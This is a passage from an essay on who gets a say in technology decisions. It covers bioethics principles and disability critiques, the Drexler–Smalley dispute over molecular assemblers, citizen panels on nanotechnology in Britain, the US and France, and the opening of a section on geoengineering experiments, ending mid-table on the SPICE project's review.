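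The Belmont Report named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice. Researchers could put these into practice by getting informed consent, weighing risks against benefits and choosing subjects fairly. Ethicists later expanded the list to four: autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm and justice. Someone who objected to a technology now had to show that it violated one of these principles. Theologians who wanted to discuss humanity's goals lost interest and left the debate.

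Evans argues that the principles won because they suited officials, not because they were ethically better. Unelected officials in a democracy cannot easily defend a rule by citing their own moral or religious beliefs. A short list of supposedly shared values lets them show how they reached a decision without appearing to impose their own views. *Adapt or perish?* describes a similar change in European research, where professional ethicists preferred case studies and principles to the broad critiques of medicine common in the 1970s.

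Some people object to genetic engineering because they think humans should not have the power to alter future generations. The change left this objection out, since none of the four principles covers it. Apart from safety, the best objection bioethicists could find was that people who do not yet exist have not consented, which Evans considers a poor way to express a responsibility to future generations. Restrictions were still possible, however, and NIH's advisory committee refused for more than thirty years to consider germline changes.

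The officials' position is reasonable for an ethics board reviewing a single study, because patients of different faiths need rules they can all accept. It is weaker for national policy on a technology that could change what people value, because making that policy includes choosing goals. Evans wants bioethicists to do less of this policy work. According to a review in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, he thinks they should not recommend public policy without considering widely held values.

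Bioethicists reply that critics describe the field too narrowly. *Global bioethics* rejects the idea that it is uniform or static, or has learned nothing from feminist theory and AIDS activism. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The rise and fall and rise again of bioethics* likewise argues that the field has grown to include public health and what it means to be human. These replies rebut the claim that bioethicists never discuss goals, but Evans accepts that philosophers and other scholars still debate goals in books and journals. His complaint is mainly about hospitals, ethics boards and government commissions, and the range of academic work does not show that discussions there are equally broad.

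### Speaking for disabled people

*What Can We Learn From a Human-Rights Based Approach to Disability* links the campaigners' slogan "Nothing about us without us" to the disability civil rights movement in the 1990s. Disability-rights campaigners object when professionals decide what is good for disabled people without giving them a say.

Prenatal screening is a central example. Many disabled scholars and activists argue that poverty and exclusion cause much of the suffering that other people attribute to disability. They ask what justifies trying to prevent an impairment if it is not bad in itself. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* traces this argument through decades of debate over genetic testing.

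Non-disabled experts may also misjudge disabled people's lives. *Caring for people with disability and human growth* mentions studies in which over 80 percent of doctors treating disabled people thought their patients had a poor quality of life. Disabled people and their families tend to be much more positive. A bioethicist who learned about disability mainly from doctors could easily repeat the mistake, though the figure doesn't prove that bioethicists share the doctors' view.

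The four principles can make such mistakes harder to challenge. Evans gives the example of a trial of cochlear implants, devices that help some deaf people hear. A critic might fear that the trial will lead society to value deaf people less. An ethics board looks for harm to individual participants, so the critic would have to recast her concern as an injury to one of them. *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* finds a related problem in rules for rationing scarce treatment, where vaguely worded principles can disadvantage disabled patients.

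Bioethicists can answer that justice, one of their four principles, already covers unequal treatment. Evans agrees that this gives disability scholars an advantage over other critics, and notes that one of them testified to a National Academy of Sciences panel on gene editing. Testifying gave that scholar a hearing, but not the share in the decision that campaigners ask for in their slogan.

### The price of being heard

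Bioethicists had to appear impartial and give advice that doctors and officials could use, but they did not have to become doctors. Baker, in *Bioethics Best Response to Populist Polemics*, urges colleagues to stick to careful research because politicising the field would undermine their claims to impartiality and expertise. The historian Charles Rosenberg, whom Evans quotes, took a harsher view of their independence, writing that bioethics had "taken up residence in the belly of the medical whale".

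AIDS activists could be openly partisan, because researchers needed patients for their trials and activists could organise large protests. But they had to master virology and statistics, often while ill or caring for dying friends. This became harder for newcomers as the work grew more technical. Fauci wanted activists to tone down their rhetoric in return for committee seats.

Learning the science also changed what the activists asked for. Garance Franke-Ruta, a treatment activist, told Epstein that ACT UP had sometimes achieved the impossible because its members did not know what was impossible. The more they learned, she said, "the less we were able to ask for".

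## Ruling a critic out of science: Drexler and nanotechnology

AIDS activists won seats on research committees by learning the science. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, had a doctorate from MIT and had written a technical book, but he had almost no part in the American nanotechnology programme that his ideas had helped inspire.

### Machines that place molecules

Chemists usually mix substances and let random motion bring the molecules together. In 1981 Drexler proposed positioning the molecules mechanically instead. A tiny machine, which he later called an assembler, would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object it was building. Once a bond formed, the machine would pull away, leaving a few atoms behind, and repeat the step elsewhere.

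His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to the public under the name nanotechnology. He predicted that assemblers would create great wealth without pollution, repair human cells and open space to settlement. He also warned that self-copying assemblers might escape control and consume everything alive, leaving only "grey goo".

Drexler was both a promoter and a critic because he thought nobody could prevent the technology. He wanted the United States and its allies to develop it first and to work out in advance how to control it. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to tell people about the technology's possibilities and dangers.

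Whether Drexler was an outsider depended on how people defined the field. He had earned a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology at MIT in 1991, and his book *Nanosystems* (1992) set out the physics of the machines in detail. Anyone who counted theoretical design as research could call him a practitioner. Laboratory chemists could reply that he had never built any part of an assembler, but they hadn't either. Since nobody had made an assembler, nobody had contributory expertise in making them.

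### How scientists took over the word

In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced the meaning of "nanotechnology" in the United States from 1986 to 2005. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists. They read 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories.

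In the late 1980s, they found, the few scientists who had heard of Drexler's ideas considered them science fiction. The word "nanotechnology" was more attractive. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined only by size, as work at scales of 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This definition covered much of chemistry and physics and did not require anyone to believe in assemblers.

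American lobbyists later saw nanotechnology as a way to win money for physics and engineering, whose budgets were stagnant while biomedicine's grew. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. In his speech, he borrowed from Drexler's version of the story, crediting the physicist Richard Feynman with asking what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one.

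Three months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Scientists who had benefited from Drexler's promises now had to deal with his warnings. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, told *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

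Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, became Drexler's best-known opponent. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a form of carbon. He said *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology, and he had spoken at Foresight's conferences. By 2001 he was a leading advocate of the federal initiative and had co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes.

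That September, Smalley wrote in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American, that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive. He argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the available space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would stay bonded to the finger that held it.

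Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, a magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it on 1 December with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduced the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in living cells, join molecules without gripping every atom. An assembler would likewise position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours.

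Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but asked where an assembler would get them. He argued that enzymes work only in water and therefore cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. He added that if Drexler had a dry substitute in mind, Drexler was relying on chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and computer-controlled arms would bring the molecules together, and holding them in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the molecules or their positions, or make something else.

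In the last letter, Smalley wrote that positioning molecules was not enough to control how they reacted. Atoms have to follow a particular path during a reaction, and pushing two molecules together would usually produce an unwanted one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably. This was his best argument, because experiments could test it. His argument about fingers was much weaker, because it ruled out a machine that Drexler had not proposed.

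### Arguments about who may speak

Both men mixed technical arguments with others that had no bearing on whether an assembler could work.

| Argument | Made by | Bearing on whether assemblers are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers would be too fat and too sticky | Smalley | None, unless assemblers need fingers |
| Most reactions would go wrong | Smalley | Strong, once someone measures how often they do |
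| The analysis in *Nanosystems* had survived ten years of scrutiny | Drexler | Weak without experiments |
| Failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament" | Drexler | None |
| Drexler lived in a "pretend world" | Smalley | None |
| Drexler and his circle had "scared our children" | Smalley | None |

The charge about children came from a talk Smalley gave to about 700 school pupils near Houston. He read the 30 best essays that pupils had written beforehand. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. Smalley asked other chemists to help him reassure the children. But if he was wrong about the chemistry, the children had reason to be afraid and to want the danger investigated.

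Smalley also engaged in boundary work. He wrote that he had led Drexler into a room to talk about "real chemistry", and that Drexler had walked out and gone back to his "mechanical world". Drexler addressed him as "Prof. Smalley", while Smalley wrote "Dear Eric". In *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a trade journalist wrote that Smalley sounded like a professor scolding a student.

### The magazine's part

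Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, studied the exchange and later accounts of it. They argue that editors and journalists did boundary work too. They use the term "para-scientific media" for publications closely linked to scientific journals but also addressed to other readers. In their view, members of these media recruited Drexler and Smalley to reduce many uncertainties about nanotechnology to two opposing positions, and this influenced policy and research agendas.

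The presentation of the feature supports them. The magazine called it a "Point-Counterpoint" and posed a yes-or-no question, whether assemblers were "physically possible". In January it printed readers' responses, *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004), under the heading "Views from the gallery". Foresight also announced, in *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge*, that Smalley had failed to defend national policy.

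Others took more moderate positions. *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a report by Nelson and Shipbaugh for the research organisation RAND, had already concluded that nobody could judge the long-term prospects without much more research, and that a careful feasibility study would be useful. The physicist Richard Jones thought designers of molecular machines should learn from biology, because water and random motion make the nanoscale very different from a factory floor.

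But Smalley and Drexler were quarrelling before the magazine became involved. Smalley had already written "never", and Drexler had already published his challenge. Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, traces the dispute to their differences over the goals, methods and theories of nanotechnology, and over how to think about an assembler. Drexler was planning a manufacturing system, while Smalley was asking about individual reactions. A longer exchange with a better question might have brought them closer to an experiment that both would accept.

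### The study that Congress dropped

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law two days after the magazine's issue date. An earlier version of the bill would have required a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for his proposal, was feasible. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, a late change replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, which scientists already knew worked, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them.

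An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, nevertheless mocked the idea of a "devious cabal" and called those who complained "denizens of their mom's basements". The essay is openly sympathetic to Drexler, but its most important evidence is the Alliance official's admission.

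The exchange of letters cannot explain the change, because the House debated the bill on 20 November, before the magazine published them. Smalley's earlier article may have contributed to it. Drexler complained that Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective" in changing how people saw the issue.

Drexler's supporters were heard in some discussions. Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified at a congressional hearing in April 2003, and Granqvist and Laurila found that long-term dangers dominated it. But no futurists took part in the federal initiative's workshop on nanotechnology's effects on society that December. Foresight also received no government money, though that does not prove that officials rejected good proposals. The deleted study is better evidence of exclusion, because it would have examined Drexler's claims without committing anyone to fund work on them.

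### The 2006 assessment

Drexler eventually got an independent review. Congress had asked the National Research Council only about self-assembly, but the council's committee decided to consider more complex manufacturing as well. The committee held a workshop in February 2005 and published its conclusions in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the council's review of the federal programme.

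The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated by experiment. A computer model could show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee compared such work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket.

It also explained that reliability matters because the chance of a serious mistake grows with the number of parts. A process that works well for a small object can fail almost every time for a large one unless it can correct errors. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

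The committee gave Drexler a fairer answer than Smalley had. It did not accept that assemblers were impossible, but it did not share Drexler's confidence that they would work. It also weakened Smalley's claim about water by pointing out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment.

The answer had little effect on spending. Around the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's lecture, in 2009, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, including the basic experiments the council had recommended. Jones replied that the government had no doubt paid for some work on using microscopes to move atoms and trigger reactions, but that this approach had so far proved harder and less useful than expected.

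### What experiments have shown since

In 2026 a private company in Ottawa, CBN Nano Technologies, reported experiments close to what Drexler had described. Ralph Merkle, whose computer modelling Drexler had cited against Smalley, was a co-author.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used upright molecules as tools, each carrying two carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. They removed the cap, lined the tool up with a prepared spot on a silicon surface and brought the two together at zero voltage. The carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the tool away, its bond to the carbon broke, leaving the two atoms on the surface.

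They placed 18 carbon atoms in the shape of an X and also added carbon to carbon already on the surface. In a sequence of four transfers that built an eight-atom pattern, the steps succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, which gives about a 70% chance of completing all four. Even at 97% a step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed only about 5% of the time, whereas Drexler had predicted reliability like that of a computer's switches.

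The company's second paper is directly relevant to Smalley's last argument. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, without the prepared spots. The tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon, replacing its one germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

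Smalley was therefore right that pushing molecules together can easily cause the wrong reaction, but Drexler's remedy of changing the molecules or the conditions worked. The experiments also show that precise chemistry is possible on a dry surface in a vacuum, but not that an assembler is possible. Neither team made a machine, let alone one that could copy itself. The list of reliable reactions is still short, and Cowie and colleagues worked at about −269 °C with a laboratory microscope far larger than anything they built.

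### Why Drexler lost his place

Scientists and officials rejected Drexler's ideas partly because the evidence for them was weak. Scientists dismissed the ideas in the late 1980s, long before they had a national programme to protect, and officials had a good reason to spend money elsewhere because experiments were lacking. Muehlhauser allows that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain why Drexler's field grew so slowly. But those doubts do not explain why an industry group would lobby against a study that could have confirmed them.

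Fear of losing money explains the lobbying better. According to Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think*, companies worried that talk of nanobots would scare off funding or lead to a moratorium, which the Canadian campaigners ETC Group had already demanded. Scientists had also recently seen public opposition block genetically modified crops in Europe. Smalley had a company and a national programme to defend. These interests don't make his chemistry wrong, and he had already dismissed such visions in testimony to Congress in 1999, before Joy's article caused alarm.

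Drexler's own approach probably hurt him too. Muehlhauser suggests that Drexler and his allies antagonised chemists by seeking public attention before they had done much technical work, and by being dismissive of established fields. Drexler had published a technical paper five years before *Engines of Creation*, but *Nanosystems* came six years after that book. By then many newspaper stories about nanotechnology were reviews of science fiction novels. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much difference Drexler's approach made.

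Drexler's popular writing also gave him most of his influence. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that futurists' stories made the public and the government receptive to nanotechnology. But Drexler could not easily use this influence to gain a say in decisions. Nanoscientists needed little more from him once they had the word "nanotechnology" and the money, whereas AIDS researchers continued to need patients for their trials.

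### What happened to the warnings

If assemblers were impossible, nobody had to plan for their dangers. Scientists turned the discussion of risk to the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, which companies were already using. That risk was more urgent and much easier to study, but people could study it without ignoring the risks of assemblers. The public continued to worry about grey goo, partly because scientists who rejected Drexler's machines still promised that nanotechnology would be revolutionary.

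Foresight changed its message so that people would keep listening. In January 2004 Peterson told supporters to expect "a shift toward beneficial uses", and she and Drexler said the institute needed to play down self-replication. There was also a technical case for playing it down. That year Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper on the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. In October 2005 the institute announced a new mission: "To ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology."

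## Citizen panels on nanotechnology

While Drexler was losing his place in American nanotechnology, governments began to encourage people who had barely heard of the subject to discuss it. The governments wanted to avoid another dispute like the one over genetically modified (GM) crops.

### Why governments asked early

At the start of the 1990s, British officials assured people that beef was safe despite mad cow disease, and the crisis that followed damaged trust in official science. In 1996 imports of GM soya set off a second dispute. Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday (2007), in *Democratic technologies*, trace the government's interest in public discussion to these two episodes. They cite the think tank Demos, whose researchers argued that officials had consulted people about GM crops too late to affect how companies developed them.

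Upstream engagement means consulting the public before anyone has fixed a technology's design and uses. Its supporters had different aims. Greenpeace's Doug Parr wrote in *NanoJury UK* that campaigners needed early influence "rather than trying to stop any messes that develop" once governments and companies had committed themselves. The British government, in its 2004 science strategy, worried that public scepticism might hold back technologies that were ready for use. Both could support early discussion, but they would disagree about what to do if the public disliked what it heard. *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics* adds that organisers need to ask new kinds of question as well as consult people earlier.

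The ETC Group, which had campaigned against "Terminator" seeds under its earlier name, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, entered the debate uninvited. In 2002 it called for a moratorium on using manufactured nanoparticles in research and new products. It went further in January 2003 with an 80-page report, *The Big Down* (2003). According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group now wanted to halt all research and development on molecular manufacturing, as well as commercial production of new nanomaterials. In April, ETC Group (2003) argued that children's sunscreens already contained nanoparticles, and that regulators did not test a nanoscale material if they had already approved it in a larger form.

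Specialists took only part of this seriously. Kevin Ausman, who helped run a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, said ETC was the first nonscientific group to start addressing the toxicity of nanomaterials. But he was dismayed that it also warned of "green goo", which he considered science fiction (Taipei Times, 2003).

In the summer of 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. They published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) the following July. As Gavelin and colleagues explain, the two academies thought nanotechnology was still upstream because its direction, its social effects and public attitudes were all unsettled. They wanted a broad debate about which directions were desirable and who should benefit from public spending. They also advised against releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment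 until scientists knew more about them, a much milder version of what ETC had asked for.

The government agreed that public dialogue would be "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies". This wording suggests that officials had already decided nanotechnology should have a future.

The US *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) requires the federal programme to hold "regular and ongoing public discussions", for example through citizens' panels. The council in charge of the programme must "take into consideration" any resulting suggestions, but it does not have to reply to them. It must, however, report every year on how far the programme has followed the recommendations of an advisory panel drawn mainly from universities and industry. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent*, argue that the Act never resolves the tension between developing nanotechnology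 quickly and dealing with society's concerns about it.

### NanoJury UK, 2005

Parr started Britain's first citizens' jury on nanotechnology. Greenpeace ran it with Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre, a research centre at Newcastle University and *The Guardian*. The government included the jury in its list of public engagement projects but did not pay for it.

The organisers wanted people policymakers rarely hear from, so they wrote to people on the electoral register in Calderdale, West Yorkshire, and asked youth and community workers to suggest others. Sixteen residents took part. They chose the subject for their first eight evenings, which was young people, exclusion and crime in their area.

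They then spent ten sessions of two and a half hours each on nanotechnology. After an introduction, they questioned six witnesses chosen by an oversight panel with members from several interest groups. A panel of scientists checked that the evidence was accurate and balanced.

The jurors agreed unanimously that manufacturers should label nanoparticles in plain English and test them as if they were new substances, but they did not ask for a ban. They wanted the government to be more open about its spending on nanotechnology and to favour technologies that helped with long-term health and environmental problems. They also asked for a committee, including members of the public, to decide when to hold more juries.

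Parr admitted that the list might look like "a mixture of the obvious and the implausible". One recommendation was that nanotechnology would be good only if it gave people more leisure time. But he thought the jurors had exposed a real gap when they asked where public money was going, because nobody on the oversight panel could give them an overview either.

### The American forum, 2008

Arizona State University and North Carolina State University ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum as a federally funded research project. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) describe in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* how they adapted a Danish method in which ordinary citizens question experts and then agree on advice for parliament.

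Six universities, from New Hampshire to California, advertised in newspapers and online for participants. They selected 74 people and paid them $500 each. The group roughly matched the country by sex and race, but only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% nationally, and 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% nationally.

Participants discussed the use of nanotechnology, together with biotechnology, computing and brain science, to enhance human abilities. They received a 61-page background document reviewed by a Danish expert on such panels and the director of an American nanotechnology project. It included fictional scenes with technologies such as a brain chip that loads information while its owner rests and a system that tracks people by the DNA in sewage.

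Each group met for a weekend. All six then joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they could question specialists in brain implants, regulation and ethics. After a second weekend together, each group wrote its own report. All six were worried about whether regulation would be effective and wanted the public to have more information. Five wanted funders to put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people, five wanted fair access to the new technologies, and five supported public and private investment in them.

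### The French debate, 2009–10

Seven French ministries asked the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), an official body that organises public debates, to hold a nationwide debate on nanotechnology. Jean Bergougnoux, who chaired the debate, told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a medical newspaper, that the state had learned from Chernobyl, contaminated blood, asbestos and GM crops, and no longer wanted people to be able to say that it made decisions without considering their views.

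The organisers planned 17 public meetings between October 2009 and February 2010 instead of selecting a panel. They also set up a website where people could read the government's case and other documents, ask questions and post contributions. They hoped 10,000 to 15,000 people would come to the meetings, but only 3,216 did. Protesters disrupted some meetings and forced the organisers to cancel others. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, fewer than ten real discussions took place, and the last ones went out over the internet from what it called "bunkers".

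The best-known opponents were Pièces et Main d'œuvre, a small group from Grenoble. Local authorities and the Atomic Energy Commission had put €193 million into Minatec, a large nanotechnology research centre there, without holding a public debate before the main decisions. These protesters thought the national debate came too late to influence those decisions.

Since there was no panel, nobody voted on recommendations. The government summarised what it had heard in its answer to a parliamentary question, *Question écrite n° 79816*. People wanted clear information for consumers and workers, more research on toxicity, attention to privacy, and a permanent dialogue. The organisers also collected 51 position papers from interested organisations.

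### What participants learned

The American forum provides the best measurements, because participants answered the same questions before and after it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of factual questions answered correctly, out of six | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Had no opinion on the balance of risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Thought the benefits would exceed the risks | 23% | 46% |
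| Thought the risks would exceed the benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Were worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Were hopeful about them | 98% | 98% |
| Average support for government spending on enhancement research, from 1 to 11 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

In the headline of its announcement, North Carolina State University reported that education about nanotechnology and human enhancement increased public concerns. That is true, but the share of participants who expected the benefits to outweigh the risks also doubled. Most participants began without an opinion and then formed one, some favorable and some unfavorable. Hamlett and colleagues also found little sign that people had simply gone along with their group, since about 90% said its report reflected their own preferences.

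The participants were 74 volunteers, so the percentages are weak evidence about Americans in general. They also don't show how much of the change came from the discussions rather than from the experts or people's own reading. Some opinions were reactions to the organisers' fictional scenes. By the end, participants on average opposed four of the five enhancements they were asked to rate and supported only implants that would catch diseases early.

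The British evidence is weaker. Gavelin and colleagues interviewed 11 members of the public and eight scientists who had taken part in NanoJury or similar projects. Ten of the public participants and seven of the scientists called it worthwhile, but the interviews were voluntary, and Doubleday had coordinated Cambridge's part in NanoJury. In their most specific example, a woman at a project other than NanoJury asked whether she should put sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children, and the scientists could not tell her. One of them then applied for a grant to study how cells respond to nanoparticles.

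### What officials did with the results

Four NanoJury members presented their findings in London on 21 September 2005. When they asked the government when it would hold further juries, its representative could not give a date but pointed to the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, which could pass such ideas on to policymakers. People at the event concluded that no part of government thought the jury's broader questions were its responsibility, according to the *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005).

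Another official group had promised the jurors a formal response. In the Nanotechnology Engagement Group's 2007 final report, Gavelin and colleagues noted that the response had still not arrived. They studied six British projects and found little evidence that officials had used the results of any of them to shape policy.

Newspapers paid little attention either. The physicist Richard Jones, who chaired the Engagement Group, wrote on his blog, Soft Machines, that he suspected a more hostile verdict would have attracted much more coverage.

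In one British exercise, thirteen residents of east London discussed using nanoparticles to clean up polluted land, and recommended against it until scientists knew more about the long-term effects. The Environment Agency, a partner from the start, was the only institution that had formally responded to any of the projects by 2007. It wrote that the residents' conversations closely matched those among scientists.

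Recruiters for the U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum told people that it would produce recommendations for policymakers. But the forum had "no formal or direct linkage" to policymakers' decisions, according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*. Participants seem to have noticed, since they left feeling more competent to discuss such issues but less confident that their opinions or actions could affect politics.

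The French government announced a list of commitments in October 2011, including more research on environmental toxicity, labelling and further dialogue. Inf'OGM reported that the government ruled out a moratorium on product sales while it carried out these commitments. Under *Décret no 2012-232 du 17 février 2012* (2012), companies that make, import or distribute nanoparticle substances have had to declare them every year since 2013. This is the most concrete measure to follow any of the three exercises, but the debate probably did not cause it. In a parliamentary answer, the government traced the duty to two environmental laws, one of which had also called for the debate.

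### A hearing without influence

Critics therefore had good reason to say that the panels listened to people but did little else. NanoJury did not reach even the Consult level of the participation scale, because nobody told the jurors what had happened to their advice.

The organisers also chose the questions. When the Calderdale jurors could pick their own subject, they picked crime and exclusion. In France, the official subject was the "general options" for developing and regulating nanotechnology, which left little room for people who did not want it developed. In Britain, the questions were so broad that one evaluator found it "very difficult to get a grasp of what there is to discuss", and the resulting advice was often too general for any one department to act on.

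Pièces et Main d'œuvre (2009) explained why they stayed away from the Grenoble meeting with a slogan they attributed to the telephone company France Telecom: "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter" (getting people to take part means getting them to accept). They argued that nobody could manage nanotechnology, GM crops or nuclear power, and that rules at the margins could not satisfy them. The AIDS activists who walked into a research meeting had wanted seats on the committees. Such seats would not have given these protesters what they wanted, which was for the research to stop.

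The slogan poorly predicted participants' opinions, since the American forum made people more worried and less keen on public spending. The protesters had a stronger case if they meant that officials could use a debate to make a settled policy look open, because the British government had talked of "securing a future" for the technology before any jury met. This risk was a good reason to boycott the French meetings, but it did not justify preventing other people from holding them. Chantal Jouanno, the junior environment minister, told the Assemblée nationale that the disruption was a denial of democracy.

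Organisers reply that panels were meant to inform decisions, not make them. Gavelin and colleagues argue that critics define influence too narrowly when they look for a recommendation that became a policy. Panels may work more slowly, by changing what scientists and officials think about. Many participants did not want the final say either. One participant in a British project said that taking the decision themselves "would be a step too far".

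The organisers are right that panels should not decide. Neither the 16 people from Calderdale nor the 74 paid volunteers in the United States had a mandate from their fellow citizens. But officials still owed them an answer. Another British participant said it would count as a success even if officials disagreed with the group's suggestions, as long as they had considered them. Gavelin and colleagues recommended that institutions explain, within a reasonable time, which suggestions they are and are not taking up, and why. That would have cost far less than the panels did and given officials a reason to read the recommendations.

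## Approval and refusal of geoengineering experiments

The citizen panels on nanotechnology discussed the field as a whole and had almost no effect on it. Critics of solar geoengineering achieved much more by opposing particular experiments, each of which needed a site, a host and permission.

Most of these disputes concern stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, as the particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Based on climate models, Lazard (2026) reports in *Planetary Power* that it could start to lower global temperatures within months. But the cooling would be uneven and rainfall would change too, and for some regions model results differ on whether rain would increase or decrease. A country could therefore lose rainfall because of a decision it had no part in.

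### Why critics chose small tests

Low, Baum and Sovacool (2022), in *Taking it outside*, screened 44 experiments in solar geoengineering and carbon removal and studied 21 of them closely. They note that many early experiments have met substantial opposition even though their environmental effects are minor. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* mentions an experiment that would release about a kilogram of particles, far less than an aeroplane emits on a flight.

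Opponents worried mainly about what the tests would lead to. One fear is moral hazard, in which the prospect of a technical remedy weakens efforts to cut emissions. Another is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if people masked a large amount of warming for years and then suddenly stopped. Many critics also suspect that each experiment makes the next, larger one easier to justify.

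No institution existed to settle such questions. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither, according to Lazard. Computer modelling needs no permit and few people outside the field notice it, but an outdoor test has a set date and place, and a host with a reputation to protect.

Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to the water so that plankton grow and absorb carbon. In 2007 the company Planktos planned to treat 10,000 square kilometres near the Galápagos Islands, but protests by scientists and environmental groups led to the experiment's cancellation. Two years later campaigners accused Germany of violating international guidelines by backing Lohafex, a joint experiment with India. In response, German ministries halted the work and asked for independent reviews. Low and colleagues recount that the reviewers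 supported the scientists, who resumed the experiment and had their data within weeks.

### Principles without a procedure

In 2009 a group of British academics, including the Oxford social scientist Steve Rayner, wrote five principles, later known as the Oxford Principles, for a parliamentary inquiry into geoengineering. Under these principles, governments would regulate geoengineering as a public good, the public would take part in decisions, researchers would publish their plans and results, independent bodies would assess the effects, and rules would be in place before anyone used the technology. Under the second principle, researchers would also notify and consult the people affected and, ideally, get their consent in advance.

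In March 2010 more than 150 people met to discuss rules for geoengineering research at Asilomar, a venue chosen to recall the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. The main organiser was the Climate Response Fund, headed by Margaret Leinen. Critics saw a conflict of interest because she had helped to lead Climos, a company that planned to earn carbon credits from ocean fertilisation. The participants endorsed principles similar to the Oxford Principles, but produced nothing as specific as the 1975 conference's recommendations, which ranked experiments by risk and matched each rank with safeguards.

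A scientist preparing to launch a balloon experiment therefore had principles to follow but no procedure. The Oxford Principles did not define who counted as affected by a test that released too little material to affect anyone physically.

### SPICE: a test that had to pass a gate

In 2010 Britain's research councils, the public bodies that fund university science, agreed to fund Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a £1.6 million project led by the Bristol volcanologist Matthew Watson. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers. The outdoor part was an equipment test, in which engineers would fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump a small amount of water up to it through a hose. A working version would have to reach about 20 kilometres.

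The water used in the test posed no threat to the climate, but the councils recognized that the test would be controversial. They added a stage gate, a checkpoint where a project must meet stated conditions to continue. In June 2011, a panel reviewed the plan against five criteria. The social scientist Phil Macnaghten chaired the panel, which had members who knew about atmospheric science and aerospace engineering.

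| What the team had to show | The panel's view |
|---|---|
| The test was safe, and the team had identified and managed its main risks | Met |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team would explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to everyone concerned | More work needed |
| The team had described possible future uses and effects, and would review them as knowledge improved | More work needed |
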